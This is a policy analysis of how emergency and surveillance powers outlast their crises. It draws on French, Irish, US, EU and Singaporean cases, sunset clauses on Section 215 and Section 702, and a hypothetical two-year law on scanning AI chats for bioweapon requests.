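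France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, and so did its derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights. But two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a security law that put versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. They let the government confine a terrorism suspect to a town or district, close places of worship and set up security zones around events. Parliament first set an end date for the most intrusive of these powers, but later removed that date.

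The versions of the emergency powers that France put into ordinary law were milder than the originals. A judge now had to approve house searches, and someone under an order could no longer be confined to their home. But France also lost the publicity that came with an emergency, because it no longer had to tell the Council of Europe that anything exceptional was under way or ask parliament every few months to continue it. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* treats this kind of legislation as a sign of an undeclared emergency. *Permanent Emergency*, which compares constitutions, finds that they cover how an emergency is declared in far more detail than how it must end, which makes this kind of exit easy.

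In Ireland, the change took longer and attracted less notice. Gross summarises research by Dermot Walsh on how powers from the Offences Against the State Act of 1939 made their way into the Criminal Justice Act of 1984. Police first stretched the emergency powers in counter-terrorism work. The public, lawyers and judges accepted this, and the police began to use the powers in ordinary cases too. The legislature then "enacted reality" by writing them into the criminal code, and hardly anyone remarked on where they had come from.

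### Staff and equipment

During the Second World War, American military censors read international telegrams. In August 1945, as the war ended, the Army's codebreaking agency asked the three main telegraph companies to keep handing over copies. They did so until 1975 under a programme known as SHAMROCK, which the NSA took over after the agency was created in 1952. When companies moved from paper to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could search the messages by computer. In the programme's last years, NSA analysts picked out about 150,000 messages a month to read. No court had issued a warrant, and the public learned of the programme only when Congress investigated the intelligence agencies.

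SHAMROCK could continue without anyone renewing a law. The companies had a procedure, the agency had trained staff, and someone would have had to decide to stop it. This makes it the most relevant of these histories to monitoring systems, which often cost the most at the start. Once a government has paid for sensors, databases and software, it can keep them running cheaply and find a new reason for them later.

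People also carry habits from wartime into peacetime. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, economic historian Robert Higgs gives the example of officials who worked for Henry Stimson, America's secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. He quotes Stimson's biographer on how these men took contacts and beliefs from war service back to their law offices and classrooms. Several went on to run American foreign policy during the Cold War.

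*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, a repressive state apparatus and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that emergency powers are less likely to do so than the other two, but cautions that the evidence for any such causal link is thin.

### The ratchet and its critics

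Higgs offers the best-known general theory. Government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, and the next crisis starts from that larger size. He compares this to a ratchet. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) attributes the effect to opportunists inside and outside government, who use each phase of the crisis to obtain laws, agencies and court rulings that they already wanted. Some of these outlast the crisis, and the public gets used to a larger state.

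Economists objected that many crises have no lasting effect on government spending. Higgs replies that spending is the wrong measure, because the scope and power of government can grow even when spending does not. This is true of surveillance, where a short clause in a statute can matter more than a large budget. But his reply also makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any crisis leaves behind some agency or changed attitude that a supporter could count as evidence of the ratchet.

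According to Gross, officials who have worked with fewer restraints dislike having the old ones restored. In the next crisis they compare new proposals with the last emergency instead of with normal times, so measures that once seemed drastic look moderate. He likens this to a patient needing ever larger doses of a drug. Court rulings spread the effect further. The same constitutional rules often apply to terrorism suspects and ordinary suspects, so a judge who relaxes a rule in a terrorism case often relaxes it for burglary suspects too.

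The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject most of this. Their paper *Accommodating emergencies* (2003) argues that nobody has explained the mechanism behind the ratchet, which would have to let powers rise in an emergency and then stop them from falling. It also says the theory assumes that citizens agree to changes without foreseeing that they will last. Posner and Vermeule attribute the long growth of executive power mainly to technology and population change, and point out that individual rights may have grown over the same period.

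Some historical cases support them. Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus did not outlast the Civil War era, and the United States closed the camps where it had interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Britain introduced a simple form of population-wide monitoring in 1939, when it made everyone carry an identity card. The police were still demanding the cards in 1950, when the motorist Clarence Willcock refused to show his. In his case in 1951, Lord Devlin warned against letting a continuing emergency become "a sort of statutory fiction". The government abolished the cards the following year, nearly seven years after the war ended.

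Posner and Vermeule (2004) argue in *Emergencies and Political Change* that emergencies can break up an unjust status quo. They credit the American Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Great Depression with social security. They see no reason to expect politicians to be more cynical in a crisis than at other times. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

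Their own examples of emancipation and social security, both of which lasted, suggest the mechanism they say is missing. If laws are unusually easy to pass in an emergency but as hard as ever to repeal afterwards, powers will tend to grow quickly and shrink slowly, even if no one is irrational or malicious. Politicians also have a reason to keep security powers, since they will be blamed for the next attack if they repeal one but will seldom be criticized for keeping a useless one.

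This mechanism is a tendency that strong pressure can overcome. People resented identity cards, for example, and knew exactly what they were being asked to carry. The tendency should be strongest where a power is easy to keep and few people notice it, as is usually true of secret or automated surveillance.

### Evidence across countries

Case histories are a biased sample because historians seldom write about emergency powers that lapsed quietly. Several studies have therefore looked for patterns across many countries.

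Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney combined records of declared emergencies in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 with democracy ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which relies on more than 3,000 country experts. They report 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019). In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, after allowing for influences such as economic development and inequality.

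The 75 per cent increase is relative to a low starting rate. If 2 per cent of democracies would otherwise begin to erode in a given year, the increase would bring that to 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without such a decline. The estimate also depends on the details of the analysis. A year earlier, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) gave a figure of 59 per cent for the same countries and years.

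Hafner-Burton and colleagues studied which governments derogate from human rights treaties. They counted each year in which a country faced an emergency while belonging to one of the three main treaties, and found 1,193 such cases between 1977 and 2007. States derogated in about a fifth of them. With other factors held constant, the odds of derogating were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies, and about twice as high where a court could rule on executive actions. The researchers think such governments derogate to reassure voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary.

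A country that had derogated recently was more likely to do so again. The level of political violence reliably predicted how long a derogation lasted, but neither democracy nor strong courts did. The study counts a court as strong if it has the formal power to review the executive, whether or not it uses that power. Five stable democracies with strong courts derogated for five or more years in a row: Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom had derogations in force in 28 years, more than any other state in the data.

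*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unconstitutional. A government could break the rules by, for example, keeping an emergency going beyond the constitutional time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Emergencies that needed the approval of a second legislative chamber, an apparent safeguard, were more likely to be unconstitutional, possibly because governments ignore a procedure they find slow.

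*Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. The two researchers were surprised, and thought the most likely explanation was that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The result at least counts against assuming that wider powers save lives.

### How the pandemic emergencies ended

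The COVID-19 pandemic was the closest thing to a worldwide test of whether governments end emergencies. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* counted as many as 93 states of emergency in March 2020 and an average of 51 after 1 July. The number fell by almost half within months, even though the virus was still spreading. Some countries let one emergency lapse in mid-2020 and declared another later that year, so to some extent governments were giving up the powers when cases fell and resuming them when cases rose.

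Most of the remaining emergencies ended as well. Britain let the main temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act expire in March 2022, France ended its health emergency that summer, and Congress ended the American national emergency in April 2023. These endings are the best evidence against the view that temporary powers always become permanent. Hungary was an exception. In 2022 it replaced its pandemic emergency with one based on the war in Ukraine, and then extended the new emergency.

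Governments did not always obey their own emergency rules during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the usual pattern. The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency clauses. Democracies may have had more rules to break, or their courts and journalists may have been better able to show that governments had broken them.

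*Pandemic Pass?* reports that treaty derogations during COVID-19 did not fit the earlier finding that democracies derogate most. Guatemala filed 18 notices and Peru 17. The earlier finding was based on decades of wars and insurgencies. Since it did not hold during the pandemic, it may not hold in emergencies involving AI either.

Lockdowns were also easier to end than monitoring because everybody felt them, they cost a great deal every week, and vaccines gave governments a clear reason to stop. Counts of declared emergencies do not track individual powers, such as access to health data, that may have continued under other laws. The pandemic is therefore weaker evidence about whether governments end monitoring than about whether they lift curfews.

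### What the numbers cannot show

Emergencies and democratic decline may occur together because a serious crisis causes both. In an invented example where declaring an emergency has no effect, democracies erode in 6 per cent of years with a severe crisis and 2 per cent of calm years. Governments declare emergencies in half of the crisis years but only a tenth of the calm ones.

| | Emergency declared | No emergency |
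|---|---|---|
| Crisis years | 100 | 100 |
| Calm years | 80 | 720 |
| Expected cases of erosion | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| Rate of erosion | 4.2% | 2.5% |

Democracies in this example are about 70 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, which is close to the published estimate, even though the states of emergency do not cause any of the erosion. Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for the severity of the crisis, but only to the extent that they can measure severity accurately.

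Democratic decline can also lead to emergency declarations. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a convenient first step, and might have found another method without it. Lührmann and Rooney allowed for this in 2019 by calling emergencies a potential "symptom" of a sick democracy that may also speed its decline. In Turkey, cause and symptom are difficult to separate. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people, but his government had pressured judges and journalists for years before that.

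The expert ratings are also hard to interpret, because an expert may mark a country down partly for declaring an emergency. All these studies count declared emergencies or formal notices. Most surveillance rests on ordinary statutes, so a country could greatly expand it without adding a case to the data. The cross-national evidence supports being wary of emergency declarations, but it does not show how likely a particular monitoring power is to end.

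### Dangers that grow with technology

Israel and Egypt each came to treat a particular crisis as a continuous threat. The danger of AI-assisted weapons may last as long as the technology does and grow as models improve, so a government that monitored its population to guard against them would face a continuous threat from the first day.

Annual renewal would probably be even more routine than it was in Britain. Ministers would have to tell parliament whether the danger had passed, and in most years they could truthfully say it had grown. Gross's dosage effect could occur without any new emergency. Once a law required AI companies to scan for questions about pathogens, more capable models would prompt proposals to scan for more, and legislators would judge these proposals against the scanning already in place.

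Posner and Vermeule argue instead that technology, rather than emergencies, drives the growth of state power. If they are right, there is still little reassurance about AI, which should drive that growth strongly because it increases the danger of catastrophe and also makes monitoring cheaper.

The risk that a temporary power becomes permanent matters little for some schemes, such as the screening of DNA orders, which a legislature could openly make permanent. But a device that recorded everyone would probably fail the proportionality test as a permanent measure, so its supporters would have a strong incentive to call it temporary.

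The most plausible way to end monitoring is to set a condition rather than a date. On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, so a legislature could require monitoring to end once the country's defences reached a certain standard. For example, it could end once health authorities had shown that they could produce and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus within a set number of weeks. But AI could help attackers design pathogens that defeat the new defences, and officials who wanted to keep the monitoring could always argue that the next pathogen would defeat them.

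## Expiry dates in surveillance law

Legislatures usually set a date for a surveillance power to end and seldom tie its end to a condition such as better vaccines. A sunset clause ends a law on that date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters have to win a vote to keep it. A transition clause lets activity that is already authorised continue after the law expires.

Four surveillance laws have reached their end dates in recent years, with very different results.

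| Law | First end date | What ended when it lapsed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 of the Patriot Act (US) | 31 December 2005 | New orders, except in older investigations | Lapsed since 15 March 2020 |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (US) | 31 December 2012 | No collection so far | Repealed on 12 June 2026; collection continues |
| Statutory derogation for scanning private messages (EU) | 3 August 2024 | Companies' legal cover, for almost four months | In force until 3 April 2028 |
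| AI video surveillance trial (France) | 31 March 2025 | The legal basis for the trial | Extended to 2030 |

### Section 215 and the 2015 deadline

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 357 to 66 in the House. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to order businesses to hand over "any tangible things" for terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress set this and several other new powers to expire after about four years.

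Congress then repeatedly postponed the expiry date, sometimes by years and sometimes by weeks. The May 2011 renewal passed by 72 to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House, and lasted until 1 June 2015. By that date, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had long accepted Section 215 as the legal basis for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had made the programme public.

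The Senate missed the 2015 deadline, and Section 215 lapsed for about two days. The NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk because it relied on short-term court orders that the court could no longer renew. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk programme after a six-month wind-down and extended Section 215 to December 2019. The vote was 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. This is probably the best example in favour of sunset clauses. Because the power was expiring, the intelligence agencies needed a majority to keep it and had to accept changes to get one, whereas without a deadline they would have kept it unless reformers won a majority to take it away.

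The final lapse of Section 215 was almost accidental, since each chamber voted by a wide margin for some version of a renewal. Congress had extended the provision by three months, to 15 March 2020, in a stopgap funding bill. The House passed a longer renewal by 278 to 136 on 11 March, but the Senate did not act before the deadline. In May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill.

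The transition clause for Section 215 had no end date. The old power still applied to any investigation that had begun before the lapse, and to offences that had begun or occurred before it. The FBI keeps some investigations of terrorist groups and foreign spies open for many years, so it could continue seeking Section 215 orders in those cases.

### Section 702 after its repeal

Congress created Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Senate majority for renewal shrank from 73–23 to 65–34 to 60–34. The 2024 renewal ran for only two years, to 20 April 2026.

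In April, Republican defections defeated both a five-year and an 18-month extension, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Congress extended the deadline by ten days. The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), but the Senate declined to take it up. On 30 April both chambers passed a shorter extension, by voice vote in the Senate and 261 to 111 in the House, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That bill moved the deadline from 30 April to 12 June 2026, according to the text reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

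President Trump then moved to install Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with little intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. The dispute was unrelated to the surveillance law, but the backlash helped defeat another short extension, according to Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*. *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (Knox, 2026) reports that seven Republican senators joined Democrats in voting against an extension in early June. The repeal took effect automatically on 12 June.

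Section 702 is no longer in force, but collection continued because documents issued under it remain valid until their own end dates. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets out the procedures for choosing foreign targets and handling their data. The surveillance court can approve it for up to a year, and the government then sends directives to companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) quotes the transition clause, under which any order, authorisation or directive "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration".

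Companies must still obey those directives. They keep their protection from lawsuits and may challenge a directive in court, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse an order to comply. After a predecessor law expired in 2008, the court interpreted similar wording to mean that directives remained in effect and that it could still enforce them.

The court gave its approval in March 2026 but has not published the order. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do so for all of its roughly 350,000 targets.

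It is less clear whether agencies can add new targets in the meantime, which Defense One called one of the more immediate concerns about the lapse. If they can, the repeal has so far changed very little in practice. Otherwise, the programme loses value each month as its targets change phone numbers and new suspects appear.

Supporters want to renew the law before then through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. They used the December 2023 bill to pass a four-month extension. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described this strategy to Politico. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted a vote before the new Congress took over in January because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026)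 announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the plan.

Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final defence bill, which runs to 4,110 pages and includes unrelated legislation. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) lists a new space academy among the additions and does not mention Section 702. The Senate still wanted to combine the defence bill with government funding and much else, so the text could change. House appropriators proposed funding the government only until 19 March 2027, two days after collection is due to end. If the defence bill did not renew Section 702, supporters of renewal would soon have another chance in a funding bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass.

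### The EU's refusal and reversal

The EU adopted its statutory derogation for message scanning in 2021 as a stopgap. Parliament approved it by 537 votes to 133. It was due to end in August 2024, by which time the EU hoped to have a permanent law against child sexual abuse online. The permanent law was not ready, so Parliament voted by 469 to 112 to extend the derogation to 3 April 2026. The law was still not ready in 2026, but on 26 March Parliament refused a further extension by 311 votes to 228, and the derogation expired on 3 April.

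What happened next depended on how the EU's voting rules change between a bill's first and second readings. A bill normally passes its first reading in Parliament if more members vote for it than against. If the Council, which represents the member governments, disagrees with Parliament, it can adopt its own version and send it back for a second reading. Parliament can then reject or amend that version only with a majority of all its members, 361 of 720. If Parliament does nothing, the Council's version becomes law.

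The governments sent the text back. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by a digital rights network that opposes the scanning, says that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had suggested this. The centre-right European People's Party then used an urgency procedure to bypass the civil liberties committee and put the vote on the agenda of the last session before the summer break. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject the text, with 112 not voting, but the motion fell 47 votes short of the 361 it needed.

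A law with a sunset clause expires if legislators do not act, but at second reading their inaction lets a law pass, so the members who stayed away in July in effect counted as supporters of scanning. If the extension had itself needed an absolute majority, the 276 members who voted against rejecting it would have been 85 votes short.

Parliament did improve the text through two amendments that reached the threshold. They excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, including from client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encryption. Because of these changes, the Commission had to give an opinion and the Council had to accept the amended text. The 2021 regulation already had other safeguards. For example, a person must confirm suspected grooming or previously unknown images before a company reports them, and the company may keep the data for no more than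 12 months.

Stricter amendments failed despite having more votes for than against. An amendment to limit scanning to specific suspects received 322 votes to 255, and one to stop companies from scanning for grooming received 346 to 254, 15 votes short of the number needed. The new derogation took effect on 31 July 2026 and ends on 3 April 2028.

### France's Olympic trial

In May 2023 France authorised an "experiment" with software that watches live camera footage for specified events, such as a crowd surge, an abandoned bag or someone entering a closed area. The law banned facial recognition. The trial was to last until 31 March 2025, months after the Paris Olympics in the summer of 2024.

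Parliament tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security. The trial had already expired when the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 as unrelated to the original bill. In a later submission to the Council, La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, cites the ruling as an application of Article 45 of the constitution, which requires amendments to have at least an indirect link with the bill.

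The government then put the extension in a more suitable bill, the one for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the Alps. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, Article 35 of that bill extends the trial, this time to 2027. That was an odd end date for a law about an event in 2030, and the rapporteur acknowledged in committee that the dates did not cover the Games.

The next extension came within months. In May 2026 the Sénat debated an article to prolong the trial and widen its scope, as part of a broad public order bill known as RIPOST. Parliament adopted the bill in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that Article 50 extends the trial to 2030 and no longer confines the software to particular events. Police can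 use it around buildings and public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. An authorisation can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat continues.

The trial is still officially experimental, but by 2030 it will have been in law for about seven years, apart from a gap. The authorities can now use the cameras at one place almost permanently, under an authorisation that never returns to parliament. The law's duration is therefore a poor guide to how long any particular camera will be analysing a street.

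### Who has to act

The strongest sunset clauses require a majority of the legislature to vote for renewal. Both American laws had such a clause, and both eventually lapsed. The EU law required such a vote in March but not in July. In the French trial, officials renew individual authorisations themselves, so parliament's expiry date limits only the scheme as a whole.

Legislators can also renew a power without really choosing to. When an extension is one page of a defence bill thousands of pages long, a member who opposes it has to vote against soldiers' pay as well. Guariglia (2026) objects to this practice in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. An expiry date is meant to make members consider one power on its merits. Bundling the renewal with other measures undermines that purpose, even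 though Congress passes many important measures this way and members know what is in the package.

France's rule against unrelated amendments gives more protection because a court enforces it, but it only delayed the extension. The government needed a new bill with a plausible connection to public security, and it had found two by the following summer.

The date on which a law expires can matter. The EU vote took place when more than 100 members were away, and the push to renew Section 702 came after an election, when defeated members could still vote. A deadline in the middle of an ordinary session would give fewer opportunities to hold votes under such conditions.

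### What a lapse stops

The Section 702 transition clause extended a June deadline to the following March. It also lets the government prolong the programme by obtaining a fresh certification shortly before a possible lapse. The court normally reviews the certifications every year, so the timing in 2026 may have been routine, but a less scrupulous government could exploit such a clause.

Some transition is sensible when a surveillance power expires, because companies need to know whether they are breaking the law and investigators should not have to abandon a search while a plot is under way. But the Section 215 clause was too loose because it depended on when an investigation began, which the FBI largely controls and the public cannot check. A short, fixed transition period would be safer.

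The executive may also look for another legal basis. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 6 June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies list the targets they might lose, find other ways to collect on them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An executive order could not restore every power that Congress had let lapse, but some surveillance abroad has never depended on this statute. Legislators who want an activity to stop therefore need to prohibit it as well as let the law that authorises it expire.

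The reverse can happen when a law merely permits companies to do something. In December 2020, before the EU adopted its derogation, a change in the scope of its privacy rules left message scanning without a clear legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued.

### Evaluation before the vote

An expiry date is most useful when legislators know how the power has been used. When Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, most Americans did not know that the NSA was using it to collect their phone records. The administration had prepared a classified summary for members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the government's argument that Congress had approved the programme by renewing the law. It held that the statute had never authorised bulk collection on that scale.

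Something similar happened with Section 702 in 2026. On 17 March the surveillance court issued a secret opinion along with its annual approval. According to CyberScoop, Senator Ron Wyden said the court had found major compliance problems, and the Justice Department appealed because the ruling blocked it from using certain tools to analyse communications. Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that senators agreed to the April extension in return for a request to release the opinion within 15 days. The government had still not published it when the law lapsed six weeks later. Deals like this evidently need a penalty for missing the deadline.

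In December 2023, the European Commission reported that the available data did not allow a definitive conclusion on whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies had supplied figures in different forms, and some governments had supplied very little. Despite these gaps, Parliament later extended the law for the first time.

In France the evaluation was timely and fairly clear. An independent committee reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied widely. For example, the software detected people in closed areas reasonably well but struggled with abandoned objects. The police prefect of Paris, Laurent Nuñez, had called for an extension in September 2024, before the committee finished its work. He was interior minister when the RIPOST law passed.

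Supporters had one good reply to the French committee. According to an Assemblée nationale committee record, one speaker said that time pressure had affected the choice of software and its settings, so the first trial had not shown what the technology could do. That may be true, but it would justify a longer test under similar conditions, with a clear standard for success. It is a weak argument for using the software in many more places before anyone knows whether it works.

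### A permanent law in preparation

The EU derogation was always meant to last only until a permanent regulation replaced it, and the Commission proposed that regulation in May 2022. This makes each extension easy to defend, because refusing it would leave a gap just before the permanent law arrives. It also weakens the incentive to finish negotiating, because governments that like voluntary scanning already have it, and have had it for most of five years.

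Still, the votes on the temporary law may influence the permanent one. EDRi notes that the July majorities against scanning for grooming and unknown images would have been sufficient under the ordinary voting rule. It concludes that the Council cannot get a deal that allows mass scanning through Parliament. EDRi is a campaign group, and its reading is optimistic, because members who rejected a rushed text might accept a negotiated one. The votes are still useful evidence of where a majority stood.

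### The danger of a gap

Officials argue that expiry dates put public safety at risk. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe calling Section 702 "critical" and "indispensable". In November Ratcliffe, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence warned Congress that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. If the programme is as valuable as they believe, letting it stop because of a dispute over who should run an agency would be reckless.

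There is some evidence that gaps cause harm. After Facebook stopped scanning in the EU in December 2020, reports of suspected child abuse involving the EU fell by 58 per cent, according to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Many reports are duplicates or mistakes, but some lead the police to a child who is being abused, so a fall of this size probably meant that some victims went unnoticed for longer.

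A published end date could also help an enemy, who might wait for the law to expire. This would matter most for a pandemic weapon. And a company that expects a law to end in two years may spend as little as possible on complying with it.

These are good reasons to avoid a sudden stop, but less convincing reasons to have no end date at all. Congress passed two short extensions in April 2026, and the transition clause then added nine months, so the agencies have had nearly a year to prepare for the end of Section 702 collection. The lapse of Section 215 is also reassuring, since more than six years later nobody has publicly identified an attack that it would have prevented. That evidence is limited, because investigators could still use the transition clause and other kinds of court order.

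Supporters of a surveillance law can argue at every deadline that letting it expire would leave a gap, whatever the evaluation's results. If legislators accept this argument each time, the law is permanent in practice and the expiry date only adds paperwork.

### A two-year law on scanning AI chats

Suppose a legislature passed a two-year law that made AI companies scan all conversations for requests for help with biological weapons, store what their classifiers flagged and report serious cases to the police. Companies already scan for such requests under their own terms of service, so the scanning would continue after the law expired. The legislature would have to specify what must stop, most importantly compulsory reporting and storage. Companies could remain free to refuse dangerous questions.

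Copying the transition clause from Section 702 would be a mistake. If a court could approve scanning for a year at a time, an approval given in the last week of the two-year law would let scanning continue for almost a year after the law expired. A better clause might allow 60 days to shut down the system, and a longer period only for named suspects under individual court orders.

The timetable for evaluation would be tight. Suppose companies needed six months to build the system, evaluators needed three months to write their report, and parliament wanted the report six months before the deadline. That would leave nine months of data, enough to count false flags and test the system with planted cases. The law could require companies to record the same figures in the same form from the first day, which would avoid the Commission's difficulty in 2023. It could also end compulsory reporting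 automatically if the evaluators did not publish on time.

The legislature could require a separate bill and a recorded vote for renewal. Requiring an absolute majority would prevent a repeat of the July vote in Strasbourg, because absent members would count against the scanning. It would also make an accidental lapse more likely, so allowing a single extension of up to 60 days by ordinary majority would be reasonable. A refusal to renew should stand for a minimum period, perhaps six months, unless the government could show that the danger had changed.

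In most countries one statute cannot bind the next, so a later majority could use a single clause to override the requirement for a separate vote or a waiting period. Only a constitution enforced by a court can prevent that, as Article 45 did in France for a time. Even without that protection, the majority would have to set the rules aside in public.

The danger would probably still be growing after two years, so ministers would say that this was the worst possible time to let the scheme lapse. The legislature could prepare for that argument by splitting the scheme in advance, so that the duty to refuse dangerous answers is permanent and only the rules on storage and police reports expire. An attacker who waited for the deadline would then gain very little, because the company's model would still refuse to help and an open-weight model would have been available all along.

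## Limits on using the data for other purposes

An expiry date limits how long a government may collect data, but in the meantime officials may find new uses for what they already hold. A purpose limit forbids anyone to use data for any purpose other than the one it was collected for. Monitoring for pandemic weapons would need strong purpose limits, because the police, immigration officials and a ruling party could all find uses for records of what scientists order and what people ask AI models.

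### Reuse in Singapore, France and China

Singapore launched a contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones exchanged encrypted codes over Bluetooth when their owners came close, and deleted the codes after 25 days. Owners who caught COVID-19 uploaded their stored codes to the health authorities. Ministers said the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations. The police had already done so in a murder case.

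The police relied on an existing general power in the Criminal Procedure Code to demand evidence, so neither the law nor the app had to change. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had made the promise, said he had not had the Code in mind. In February parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. Australia had been more careful, passing a law in May 2020 that made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to use data from its own app for almost anything except contact tracing.

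France used emergency powers against a new target after the attacks of November 2015, though the case did not involve data. Paris hosted a United Nations climate conference two weeks after the attacks, and the interior ministry put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest until it ended, without accusing them of terrorism. The Conseil d'État upheld the orders. The emergency law covered anyone whose conduct threatened public order, and did not require any link to the danger that had caused the emergency. The version France put into ordinary law in 2017 is better in this respect, because officials may use it only to prevent terrorism.

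Officials in the Chinese province of Henan broke the rules by using a pandemic health app against would-be protesters. The app gave each resident a green, yellow or red code, and a red code barred its holder from trains and most public places. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks that had frozen their deposits planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Their codes turned red, although they had neither caught the virus nor met anyone who had. City investigators later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five officials. The depositors noticed because they could see the codes on their own phones and compare them, whereas people on a secret watchlist would have had no such clue.

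Governments also reuse security powers for public health. Ní Aoláin, in *COVID-19, Counter-Terrorism and Emergency Law*, treats "repurposed" powers as a distinct type of emergency power and warns against using tools meant for violent people on a population facing a disease. Israel, for example, used its security service to trace infections. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI surveillance and policing systems, from the United States to China, and finds that both democratic and authoritarian governments repurposed administrative data for law enforcement or political punishment. The comparison relies on public sources about secretive systems, so it can show that reuse happens but not how often.

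### FBI searches for Americans

Many of the foreigners targeted under Section 702 talk to Americans, so the agencies hold Americans' messages too. The FBI receives data on about 3 per cent of the targets. It can search this data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant, although it would need one to tap the same person's phone. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists past searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

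These searches have become much rarer. Official figures run from December to November:

| Year ending in November | Searches for Americans | Change | New controls during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | Senior approval for sensitive searches, such as those about politicians |
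| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Lawyers approve every batch; penalties for repeated carelessness |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | Lawyers approve every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | |

The total fell by 94 per cent from 2022 to 2025, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) confirms the last three totals. The 2022 total appears in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

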